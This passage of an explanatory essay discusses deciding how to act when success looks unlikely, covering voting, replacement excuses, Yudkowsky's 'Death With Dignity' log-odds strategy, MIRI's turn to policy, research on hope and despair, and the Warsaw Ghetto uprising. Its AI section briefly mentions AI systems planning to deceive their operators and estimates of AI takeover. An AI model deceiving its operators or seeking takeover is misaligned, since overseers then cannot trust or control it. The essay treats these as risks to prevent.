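In expectation, a vote for that candidate prevents about as many emissions as an average American produces in a year, or the emissions from more than a thousand Sunday drives. If the voter is only 60 percent likely to pick the better candidate, the gain is a fifth of that (60 percent minus 40), or over 200 drives. If she does no better than chance, the gain is zero. The odds of 1 in 60 million are an average, and they are several times better in a closely fought state and far worse in a safe one.

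An informed citizen in a close race may well do more by voting than by leaving her car at home. But Freiman is right that anyone who recommends voting because it has a small chance of a large effect must also count small chances when judging whether to drive.

Some people can do much more than vote. Cecchinato says a career in climate policy or research is more likely to make a difference, but it may require large sacrifices, and a person without exceptional talent might prevent more harm in another field, such as preparing for pandemics. Rieder (2024), in *How to Make Tough Choices in a Morally Exhausting World*, rejects both the demand for moral purity and the conclusion that nothing we do matters. He advises people to ask where they can best serve, given their interests, talents and privileges. By that standard, the schoolteacher in Lisbon might get better results by teaching physics well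 than by firing a ray gun in Kansas.

### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

A scientist who contributes a great deal to a weapon's design may still say that refusing would be futile, because another scientist would take her place. Glover thinks most of us are disinclined to take this excuse very seriously, yet it is very hard to challenge if we judge decisions only by their consequences. Pomona College's course notes on his paper (2021) describe the danger that people would rationalise terrible behaviour by claiming it makes no difference. One remedy they mention, keeping the idea secret from most people, would be awkward for a moral theory to need.

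In 1973 Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children (reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*). An older chemist offers to get George a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder. So if George cares only about results, he seems to have good reason to accept.

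According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), Williams objected that utilitarianism makes us responsible for things other people do, and that thinking like a utilitarian is incompatible with keeping one's integrity. If the keener chemist invents a new poison gas, the invention is his, even if George could have kept him out of the job. This may be a good reason for George to refuse, but it does not make his refusal any more likely to prevent chemical warfare.

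The older chemist may also be wrong about the facts. Let *s* be the chance that, if George refuses, the laboratory hires someone who does as much harm as he would have, and suppose that otherwise nobody does any. Refusing then prevents, on average, a share 1 − *s* of that harm, which is zero only if *s* is 1. If the replacement would be keener than George, refusing could make matters worse. But taking the job slows the research only if George does it less well than the replacement would, perhaps for years, and his employers may notice.

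People make the same argument about AI companies. An engineer may join one because she thinks a less careful person would otherwise get the job, and a company may build a system it considers dangerous because it expects a less careful rival to build one anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, claimed in 2022 that if two leading companies held back, a third would cause the disaster about a year later.

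Even if he is right, restraint by the two companies would give eight billion people another year of life. His estimate of a year also depends on how much the third company relies on the other two. If it has been copying their published methods, it may take much longer than a year without them, but if it hires the engineers they no longer need, it may take less.

Suppose that only these three companies can build such a system. Each can truthfully say that the others would carry on if it stopped, but the three could still prevent the disaster by stopping together. A company that believes this would do better to offer to stop if the other two do, in a way that all three can check, than to race or stop alone. It loses little if the others refuse, and if they accept, none of the three can use the others as an excuse to continue. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach and to check among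 fifty companies in a dozen countries, with some of the companies working in secret.

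## How should someone who expects to fail choose what to do?

Yudkowsky's remark about the third company comes from his 1 April 2022 post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000. For most of the next two decades its staff worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system smarter than people to do what its makers intend. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem, that nobody else would solve it in time, and that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He expected managers to carry on even if researchers found signs that a system was planning to deceive its operators, because the signs would be inconclusive and competitors would be close behind.

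At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky says yes, then calls the post a preview of what he may need to say later. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish reports hearing him say nearly all of it on other days.

Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity will probably not survive, concluded that people should stop fixing their hopes on survival and aim to help humanity die with more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's *log odds* of survival, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A project that doubles this ratio earns one *bit* of dignity. When another imaginary reader asks whether dying with dignity means giving up a hopeless fight, he answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve the odds.

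A sympathetic reader of the post explained why someone would want to swap goals like this. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working tend to do nothing, even when some options are better than others. They could motivate themselves by believing the chance is good, but that false belief would distort others, such as which projects are worth funding. Changing the goal to "improve the odds" distorts their judgement less.

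### What is one bit worth?

If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Doubling them raises the chance from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With eight billion people at risk, one bit has the following effects:

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 711 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
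| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.0001 | 8,000 |

Ten bits would take humanity from a 0.1 percent chance to slightly more than 50 percent. The first bit adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds almost 17, but the tenth adds that much only because of the other nine. Someone who looks only at percentage points may dismiss the early projects as worthless, and measuring progress in log odds avoids that mistake.

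However, they do not measure expected lives saved. The bit in the last row saves 8,000 people on average, and the malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 could do the same for $40 million. If that bit costs more than $40 million, the money would save more lives on average if it went to the charity.

Log odds also help people with very different forecasts talk to each other. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the measure. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99 percent and Christiano puts it at 20 percent, and researchers then make a spectacular advance. Yudkowsky might lower his figure to 98 percent and Christiano his to 10. Both would have raised their odds of survival by about one bit, Yudkowsky from 1:99 to 2:98 and Christiano from 4:1 to 9:1. If they compared only the risk of doom,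 they would seem to disagree about how good the advance was, because Yudkowsky's figure fell by about a hundredth and Christiano's by half.

Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. If you learn that the first digit is 3, you have made the same progress whether the lock has three dials or ten, though with ten you are still very unlikely to open it.

A simple model shows when this kind of agreement is possible. Suppose that humanity survives if alignment research reaches some quality *t*. The quality it will actually reach is uncertain, with average *m*, and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with spread *s*. Then, using natural logarithms,

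log odds of survival = (*m* − *t*)/*s*

Raising *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds whatever *t* is, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about *t* will give a project the same credit. If the required quality is beyond anything people could achieve, the model no longer applies and better research doesn't improve the odds. The commenters had no way of measuring *m*, *t* or *s*, and one doubted that anyone's estimates were rigorous enough for the mathematics to matter. So a claim that some project is "worth one bit" is a judgement, though it may be easier to make than an estimate of how likely humanity is to survive.

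Christiano is more worried now. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, so the figure is not directly comparable with his earlier 20 percent. But if someone's estimate of survival fell from 80 to 50 percent, one more bit, which doubles the odds of survival, would be worth nearly twice as much to her as before. A bit adds the most when the chance of survival is about 41 percent, so further pessimism makes it less valuable only below that point.

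### When log odds and survival conflict

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a person who maximises log odds will sometimes choose a lower chance of survival. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5 percent chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance, which averages 0.55 percent. The second policy offers the better chance, but its average log odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32 percent. Someone who maximises average log odds will therefore choose the first policy and give up four million lives in expectation.

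She may also refuse free information. If she puts the chance of success at 0.55 percent and could find out whether the true figure is 0.1 or 1 percent, learning the answer will lower her log odds on average. By her own measure she is better off not knowing, even if the answer would help her choose what to do next.

Above 50 percent, the distortion is reversed. A policy that is equally likely to give an 80 or a 99 percent chance of survival averages 89.5 percent, which is worse than a guaranteed 90 percent chance. But its average log odds equal those of a 95 percent chance, so she would take the gamble.

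The reply in the discussion was that log odds are a short-term guide for people who expect many more opportunities. If a gambler has a 51 percent chance of doubling her stake and a 49 percent chance of losing it, betting all her money ten times in a row increases her wealth by 22 percent on average, but leaves her with a 99.9 percent chance of ending up with nothing. A gambler who expects to keep playing therefore stakes only part of her money each time. Similarly, if later projects will each multiply humanity's odds, it makes sense to collect small multiples now rather than stake everything on one attempt. The respondent conceded that the absolute probability is what counts in the long run.

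This is a good defence of log odds as a habit of thought, but it cannot justify choosing the policy with the 0.5 percent chance if there will be no further projects. And anyone who puts humanity's chance at 0.1 percent but confidently expects ten more projects to add one bit each, doubling the odds every time, should already put it at about 50 percent. Yudkowsky instead expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, along with more bad news.

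### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival, but he objected to calling this "dying with dignity". The phrase made him think of a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, and he wanted one that described someone still trying to win.

One answer comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. When a player is far enough behind, limiting her losses only postpones defeat. She does better to work out which cards, called *outs*, could still win her the game, and to play as if she will draw one. If two of the 40 cards left in her deck would let her win next turn, she has a 5 percent chance of winning then, provided she keeps the resources she needs to use them.

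Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy in a different frame of mind. Outside a card game, he said, most of the work may be finding outs, for example by looking for new research ideas, exceptionally talented people, or policies that would buy time. He admitted that he did not know of any outs himself. He was working on things that an out might require, in the hope that someone would come up with the rest.

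Several commenters thought that he had made real life too much like *Magic*, where a player knows what is in her deck. Someone facing a catastrophe does not know all her options, and betting on the one way out she can see may ruin others she has not noticed. She may also be wrong about how badly she is losing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the player has overestimated her opponent, and that if she has, steady play wins half the time. Steady play then wins 10 percent of such games, twice as many as the bet on two cards.

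That figure supports Yudkowsky's view of unexpected hope. He thinks that if people survive, it will be because he is wrong about the problem in some way that makes it easier, and because they are in a position to take advantage. He warns that most surprises make a hard task harder. But since nobody can predict where a helpful one might appear, his view favours preparations that would be useful in many situations, such as trained researchers, reliable information and governments that are used to talking to each other.

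One commenter also doubted that the advice works for large groups. If a hundred people each pursue a different way they might still succeed, without shared leadership, they may get in one another's way.

### "Otherwise we are doomed anyway"

Planning for the cases in which one could still win can turn into pretending that those cases are likely. Yudkowsky describes someone who is told that her scheme for saving the world depends on an improbable assumption. She replies that if the assumption is false, everyone will die whatever she does, so she may as well treat it as true.

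Her reasoning has some merit. If every plan would fail when the assumption is false, the best plan is the one that works best when it is true. But she has to be sure that no other plan would work if the assumption were false, and people who want to believe in a plan seldom check this carefully.

They also seldom stop at one assumption. They meet another unwelcome fact and set it aside for the same reason, and Yudkowsky suspects that they do not keep count. If someone makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is

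0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 0.03 percent. Even if her plan has a 50 percent chance of working in that imagined world, it has a 0.016 percent chance in the real one. A dull plan with a 0.1 percent chance would be six times better, though she might never consider it, because next to 50 percent it looks hopeless. Assumptions that tend to be true together leave a larger world than this, but she still has to estimate how large.

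Ladish separates comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right in any successful plan. Suppose that an international halt to AI development needs five independent conditions, each with a 20 percent chance, and one is a reliable way of inspecting computer chips. An engineer can work on inspection without assuming that the other four will be met. If she raises the chance of her condition from 20 to 40 percent, the whole plan's chance doubles from 0.032 to 0.064 percent. With eight billion people at risk, this gain of one bit saves about 2.6 million lives in expectation. She would be mistaken only if she told her funders that the whole plan had a 40 percent chance.

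### Nothing to lose?

People who think they are doomed anyway may also decide that they can afford to be reckless. Suppose that humanity has a 1 percent chance of survival. A desperate scheme has a 0.2 percent chance of saving everyone, but if it fails, it reduces the remaining chance by 30 percent, perhaps because governments stop listening to anyone who shares the schemers' fears. The chance of survival with the scheme is

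0.2% + 99.8% × 0.7 × 1% ≈ 0.9%

so it makes things slightly worse. Roughly speaking, a scheme helps only if its chance of success is greater than the remaining chance multiplied by the share of it that failure would destroy.

Desperate people could use this rule to justify schemes that are very unlikely to work, because the chance of success it requires falls as the outlook worsens. If humanity had only a 0.01 percent chance, a scheme with the same side effects would need barely a 0.003 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky answers that whatever makes the outlook so bad also makes the scheme unlikely to work. He compares alignment to building rockets, where a mistaken theory usually leads to an explosion. He says that in a field as untested as alignment, a plan that looks 40 percent likely to succeed on a first analysis has essentially no chance in practice.

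Even people who are certain of doom can lose the time they have before it arrives. One commenter parodied desperate planners as saying that a third world war would at least leave a 2 percent chance of solving alignment. Suppose that AI would otherwise kill everyone in ten years, and that the war starved 5.3 billion people, the number Xia and her colleagues expected to go without food after a war between the United States and Russia. Those people would lose 53 billion years of life. A 2 percent chance of giving the remaining 2.7 billion people another 40 years each is an expected gain of only about 2 billion years. Someone who counts distant generations could reach a different answer, but she would be risking billions of lives on the basis of an invented probability.

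Lying is a milder desperate measure. Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that pessimists should exaggerate the chances of success to attract supporters and money. He objects that if an unexpected chance of success appeared, pessimists who had lied would need other people to believe them at once, and nobody would have a reason to. He also says he would not break his ethical rules for a plan that was going to fail anyway.

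Commenters worried about the few readers who might draw the opposite lesson. Doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so one person with a dangerous plan may outweigh many with good ones. Ladish replied that people attracted to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That example is not very reassuring, because the cult killed more than a dozen people even though it failed to bring about the apocalypse.

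### How hard to try, and when to stop

Yudkowsky says he worked hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50 percent, knowing he could not keep it up. By 2022 he had partly burned out and was taking some time off and trying "a little less hard".

Log odds alone cannot explain this choice. If every bit of log odds is worth the same, it doesn't matter whether the probability of survival is 50 percent or 0.1 percent when one earns it. Yudkowsky explains that effort matters more where the curve relating effort to survival is steep, so he was pacing himself by the probability of survival. One bit, which doubles the odds, raises that probability 167 times as much at 50 percent as at 0.1 percent.

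Suppose a researcher can work at full speed for three years and then not at all, or at half speed for ten. The slower pace adds up to five years of full-speed work instead of three. She should choose full speed only if the next three years matter much more than the following seven, for instance because governments are about to write the rules. If the outlook is so bad that no year stands out, she has little reason to exhaust herself, and at the slower pace she would still be working if an unexpected opportunity came in year six.

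One commenter imagined a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. Over the years he realizes it won't work, but the stakes seem too high for him to stop. He would do better to try something less ambitious, perhaps inventing a flying car. Like anyone who expects to fail, he has to ask whether his next year of work would do more good elsewhere. He may find that he should pursue the same aim by a different method.

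MIRI has changed its methods several times. It first tried to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It began working on alignment in about 2003, after Yudkowsky decided the theory was wrong. In 2017 it started a large research programme, and three years later its leaders said the programme had largely failed.

### What the pessimists did next

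In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger of AI. The next year his article calling for an international ban on large AI training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and the majority leader of the US Senate opened a meeting by asking experts for their probability of doom. MIRI's leaders had expected much less interest. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

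So MIRI put policy and communication ahead of technical research. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and called this "the most viable path". One commenter objected to the change of plan, predicting that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

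If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment they would need to stop dangerous projects later. This is close to what Ladish had in mind. An off switch achieves nothing by itself, but it will let governments act quickly if some future accident frightens them into it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by MIRI staff, considers four possible paths and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the one with an off switch and a halt. MIRI's governance team has since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would halt dangerous advances while letting people go on using today's safe applications.

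In December 2025, MIRI (2025) told its donors that building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be lethal by default, but that the situation was "not hopeless" because nobody had built one yet. Earlier that year, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Soares stresses the word "if". He compares the title to saying that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he says, but it makes sense to stop it before arguing about the exact odds.

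Yudkowsky and Soares are no more confident than before that anyone can make superintelligence safe. They now aim to prevent people from building it, and failure at the first goal does not imply failure at the second. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that if two companies held back, another would soon take their place. Soares now argues that an agreement between the United States and China to track advanced chips, much as inspectors track nuclear material, would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone. If he is right that the chips are too scarce and conspicuous to hide, such an agreement would keep a third company from taking over, though the two governments would still have to reach it.

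MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes a daily news service on AI, six new governance papers, and an article urging the US government to lead the world to a halt. These are efforts rather than results. MIRI said in 2025 that members of Congress had found the book valuable, but that it was not yet clear how much of this would lead to action.

In an interview reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, Soares put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 50 percent and said he had not paid into his retirement account for ten years. He also said he did not think extinction was inevitable and was doing everything he could to stop it. His work makes sense at those odds. His decision to stop saving is harder to defend. A risk a little above 50 percent is a reason to save less for old age, but it leaves a substantial chance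 that he will live to need the money. MIRI has been more careful and aims to keep enough in reserve to pay its staff for two years.

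## Do people need hope in order to act?

Yudkowsky kept working after concluding that humanity would almost certainly fail, but many people in his position would stop. If losing hope reliably stops people from acting, telling them that a catastrophe is probably unpreventable could make the catastrophe more likely, even if the statement is true. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, mostly with messages about health and climate change.

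### Fear and belief in a remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model*, which predicts how people respond to frightening news. They consider how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them, and ignore it if it seems trivial. If it seems serious, their response depends on whether they believe that a remedy works and that they can use it. A smoker who believes both will try to control the danger by quitting. One who doubts either is still afraid, so he tries to control the fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that doctors exaggerate.

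Witte and Mike Allen pooled the results of many experiments in 2000, and their findings matched the model's predictions. Strong fear messages changed behaviour most when people also learned of an effective response, and made people most defensive when they did not. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, a fear message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so someone who saw the message would score higher than someone who did not about 58 percent of the time. Messages that told people what they could do had about twice the effect of messages that did not (0.43 against 0.21), but both kinds worked on average.

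Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues used stricter criteria in 2013, counting only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people also had reason to think the remedy would work. That supports Witte, but very few experiments qualified.

Most of this research concerns dangers such as smoking, for which there is a remedy that one person can use. A message that leaves out the remedy is also different from one that says none exists. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about how people respond when told that a catastrophe is unpreventable.

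### Hope and climate action

Surveys address the question more directly. In December 2013, researchers questioned 1,310 Americans, excluding those who were sure the planet was not warming. People who expected humanity to rise to the occasion were more willing to write to officials or sign petitions, and so were people who doubted that others would do enough. Those who trusted nature or technology to solve the problem were less willing, as were fatalists, who thought it was too late or out of human hands. With the other attitudes held constant, someone one standard deviation more fatalistic was 0.29 standard deviations less willing to act, while someone one standard deviation more hopeful about people was 0.17 standard deviations more willing.

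These are correlations, and the measure of fatalism makes them hard to interpret. The measure included the statement that humans can't affect global warming because "you can't fight Mother Nature". Someone who agrees may doubt that people are causing the warming, and that doubt, rather than a loss of hope, would explain their lack of interest in climate policy. The researchers also asked only what people would do if someone they liked and respected asked them to, and people often don't do what they say they will.

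Action may also produce hope. When interviewers asked people at a climate march what made them hopeful, some said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw the crowd. Others still felt none and were marching out of duty.

People who feel more despair sometimes also act more. *The Value of Climate Despair* (Menges and Altehenger, 2025) cites three studies by Lucy Bird and colleagues. The participants supported racial equality or climate justice, and in all three studies, those who felt more political despair also took more part in conventional action, such as voting and peaceful demonstrations. This may be because the people who care most about a cause are the most likely both to protest and to despair when it goes badly.

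Researchers have to assign messages at random to find out what causes people to act. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* cites a shortage of such experiments as a reason for the project, which gathered data from 63 countries in 2022 and 2023. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers assigned 59,440 people to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention, a gloomy message meant to arouse negative emotions, increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, the largest effect of any intervention on that measure.

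Sharing a post takes little effort, so the researchers also offered participants a tedious task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations. Each page they completed paid for planting a real tree. None of the interventions increased the number of pages people completed, and the gloomy message appeared to reduce it.

The gloom may not have caused the drop in tree planting. An appeal to work together and a letter to someone in a future generation also seemed to reduce it, and neither was gloomy. The interventions with this effect were the ones that took longest, so participants may have had less time or patience left. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them. The experiment shows that a gloomy message can prompt an easy act. It does not show whether gloom discourages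 harder ones, and arousing negative emotions is different from convincing people that nothing will work.

A 2025 experiment by Danielle Goldwert and colleagues, which tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans, found a larger effect. The most consistently effective intervention told people that they could achieve results together and that taking part would make them feel better. It increased public, political or financial support for climate action by up to 10 percentage points. Because this intervention combined two messages, the results don't show how much of the effect came from the belief that action works.

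Isolating the effect of hope itself is harder still. Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, compared a message about climate damage with messages about the power of political action, and traced their effects through hope, fear and anger. Researchers can randomly assign messages but not emotions, so if a message makes people both more hopeful and more active, it may have changed their behaviour in another way, such as by telling them whom to write to. News about climate action can also raise hope while reducing fear, and both emotions are associated with more support for climate policy.

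There is much less evidence about AI. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 participants, in which headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The experiments did not test whether people who think an AI catastrophe is inevitable do less to prevent it.

### The Warsaw Ghetto

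No experimenter could ethically test what people do when they expect to be killed, but there are a few historical cases. The best known is the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943.

The German occupiers sealed the Warsaw ghetto in November 1940, confining more than 400,000 Jews. Between July and September 1942 they deported about 265,000 to the Treblinka death camp and murdered nearly all of them. When the deportations began, some underground activists wanted to fight, but most community leaders opposed them, fearing reprisals against everyone and still hoping that the Germans would spare most of the ghetto. Young activists founded the Jewish Fighting Organisation in July 1942, but it had almost no weapons.

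By the autumn of 1942 perhaps 55,000 to 60,000 people remained in the Warsaw ghetto, and they knew that Treblinka was a death camp. When the Germans resumed deportations in January 1943, fighters led by Mordechai Anielewicz slipped into a column of deportees and attacked the guards. The Germans halted the deportation after a few days. Many residents thought the fighters had stopped it, and they began to dig bunkers.

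On 19 April, the eve of Passover, German troops returned to empty the ghetto. About 700 fighters from two organisations met them with pistols, grenades and petrol bombs and drove them back that day. The German commander, Jürgen Stroop, then burned the ghetto block by block. Anielewicz died on 8 May in his command bunker, and on 16 May Stroop blew up the Great Synagogue to celebrate his victory. A few dozen fighters escaped through the sewers.

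*Hope and Honor* (Ozacky Stern, 2024), a review of the sociologist Rachel Einwohner's 2022 book of that name, describes her explanation of why an uprising took place in Warsaw but not in the ghettos of Vilna and Łódź. The Warsaw fighters saw no opportunity, although theories of protest often hold that people rebel when they see one. They organised once they had concluded that the Germans meant to kill them all, and they were sure they would die. They equated resistance with honour, and they could still choose how to die.

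In Vilna, hope discouraged an uprising. Jacob Gens, who led the ghetto's Jewish council, told people that they would survive if they worked, and most of them opposed armed resistance. Members of the underground eventually left to join partisans in the nearby forests. Łódź was cut off from its surroundings, and much of the anger there was directed at the ghetto's own leader, Chaim Rumkowski.

Three ghettos are too few to separate the effect of hopelessness from the effects of leadership, geography and access to weapons. Einwohner also drew on about 120 survivors' testimonies, which leave out the many fighters who died. Hopelessness alone was clearly not enough to make people fight, since others who expected to die prayed, tried to escape or killed themselves. Ozacky Stern notes that armed resistance appealed mainly to young people with no families to look after.

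The uprising nevertheless shows that people can fight without expecting to survive, but not that they can act without hoping for anything. Anielewicz had given up hope of surviving, yet he wrote in a letter during the fighting that his life's dream had come true, because he had seen Jews defend themselves in the ghetto. The residents who dug bunkers after January may have hoped to live.

The fighters also differed from most people who despair about a future catastrophe because they expected the Germans to kill them whether they fought or not. They therefore did not expect fighting to shorten their lives by much. A climate campaigner who gives up can go back to a comfortable life, so hopelessness may affect her differently.

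### What is despair?

In McKinnon's account, a person hopes for something if she values it, wants it for that reason and believes it is possible. Someone who wants to live forever but knows she can't is fantasising. Despair, the loss of hope, typically weakens the will, because people tend to stop trying when they think they can't achieve an aim. McKinnon adds that if they are right, they are often better off stopping. Despair is tragic when they give up something worth having because they wrongly believe they can't get it.

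McKinnon allows an exception in a note: a person in despair about an aim may still have the will to go on because she promised someone who has since died that she would never give up. If a promise can do that, perhaps anger, habit or loyalty to colleagues can too, and McKinnon's claim then describes what usually happens.

The odds alone can't explain the difference between hope and despair. Suppose you and I both want to keep global warming below 2°C, and we both think there is a 5 percent chance of doing so. You may be hopeful while I despair. Ariel Meirav raised this problem in 2009, and Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* sets it out and describes Jakob Huber's solution. Huber thinks a hopeful person can see a way to reach the goal and regards it as a genuine possibility, while a despairing person either sees no way or can't take it seriously. Andrew Chignell thinks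 the difference is that you focus on the outcome as possible, while I focus on it as unlikely.

If either is right, a forecaster can honestly tell people that they have a 5 percent chance of success without taking away their hope, especially if she also explains how they could succeed. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf calls evidence of this kind "hope-makers". *Climate Hope* (André 2022), a review of his book, describes them as facts, theories and other people's actions that show an outcome to be possible and also make it more probable. Unlike hope, optimism is confidence that things will probably go well, and it can be an excuse for doing nothing.

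In *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, Chignell also considers how despair undermines moral resolve. His example is people who think it is wrong to buy certain industrial products but are so demoralised by how little their own choices achieve that they keep buying them. He adapts an argument Kant gave for religious faith. If someone can't keep to a moral resolution unless she thinks it might make a difference, she has a practical reason to think so, provided her evidence doesn't rule it out. So someone who knows that too few people are coming to Kansas to destroy the asteroid can't use this argument to persuade herself that her ray gun will help. The argument also doesn't apply to people who can keep their resolutions without such a belief, as the marchers who came out of duty seem to have done.

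### Is despair ever the right response?

Nguyen thinks despair about climate breakdown is *apt*, meaning that it fits the facts, as anger fits an injustice. He grants that individuals may be able to make a difference. But the harm from a flight may occur decades later on a distant island, there are too many victims to take in, and the institutions that should act do not. All this weakens people's ability to act, and in his view despair correctly represents that weakness. A person who knew all the facts and felt no despair would not fully grasp how hard the problem is.

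The weak point in this argument is the step from "weakened" to "closed". Nguyen describes despair as an emotion that represents the world as closed to intervention. If people can make a difference, that representation is inaccurate. The obstacles he lists seem to justify frustration or alarm more clearly than despair.

Menges and Altehenger avoid this difficulty because they think despair need not be about powerlessness. In their account, people in despair believe that a great loss has already happened or is very likely, and suffer intensely because of it. Their example is someone from Kiritimati, a low-lying Pacific atoll, who expects the rising sea to drive her from her home. She may be right and still think that something could prevent it, though probably nothing will. Her despair is then accurate, and it shows other people how much she cares about the island.

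Menges and Altehenger suggest that despair may also be useful. Experiments indicate that sad people deliberate for longer and rely less on stereotypes. Despair resembles sadness, so it might lead people to pause and rethink their plans. But despair is more intense than sadness, and someone in great pain may be unable to plan at all. Menges and Altehenger admit that their argument is armchair reasoning, and they don't recommend that people cultivate despair.

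AIDS activism offers better evidence that despair can lead to action. The sociologist Deborah Gould found that widespread despair over the deaths of friends and lovers preceded and accompanied the rise of direct-action AIDS activism in the United States in the 1980s. She thinks this despair spurred activists to abandon familiar methods and risk new ones. Like the people in Warsaw, they had seen the safer course fail.

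Even if despair makes people less effective, asking them to suppress it burdens them. Nguyen imagines a scientist who has spent years presenting worsening data to politicians and knows that they will dismiss her if she sounds desperate. She has to choose between responding truthfully to what she knows and being heard. He calls this an *affective injustice*, borrowing the term from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, because the burden falls on someone who has already done more than most. He accepts that, with so much at stake, she may have good reason to bear it, but he objects to the assumption that usefulness always comes first.

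### Trying without expecting to succeed

Mara van der Lugt's *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) defends people who expect things to go badly and work to improve them anyway. She distinguishes this pessimism from fatalism and counts Sitting Bull among the hopeful pessimists. In 1876 the Lakota leader and his allies destroyed much of George Custer's regiment in a war they were going to lose. Nguyen thinks it just as conceivable that some of the Lakota fought out of despair, but he concedes that he doesn't know what they felt. Both descriptions fit what the Lakota did, so we can't tell from the battle which of them is right.

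Some philosophers hold that a person can't intend to do something if she believes she won't do it, but it seems she can still try. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his paper to make ten carbon copies at once. He isn't confident that he is succeeding, but if all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally. A basketball player who throws from the far end of the court in the last second expects to miss, but she is still trying to score.

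It is much less clear that people can try to do what they are *certain* is impossible. If you offer a man $1,000 to try to lift a lorry, he can grip the bumper and strain. But if he is certain he can't lift it, he seems to be trying only to earn the money. So trying may require hope in McKinnon's sense, the belief that success is possible, but it doesn't require a hopeful mood or good odds. Of the people McKinnon would call despairing, only those who think success is impossible have this difficulty.

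People who see no hope of achieving a large aim can usually choose a smaller one. The ghetto fighters were trying to hold a street corner until the afternoon, not drive the German army out of Poland, and they had good reason to think they could hold it.

### The climber's leap

Expecting to fail can also make failure more likely. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, which he reprinted in 1897, the American philosopher William James imagines being stuck on a mountain in the Alps, able to escape only by a dangerous leap. He has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, he will be steadier and may get across. If he hesitates until he is exhausted and then jumps in despair, he falls. James concludes that it would be foolish not to believe what one must believe to survive.

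McKinnon explains why despair is harmful with a similar example, in which a walker stands at the edge of a crevasse. The walker doesn't know how likely she is to make the jump, but she has the best chance if she jumps as if she can.

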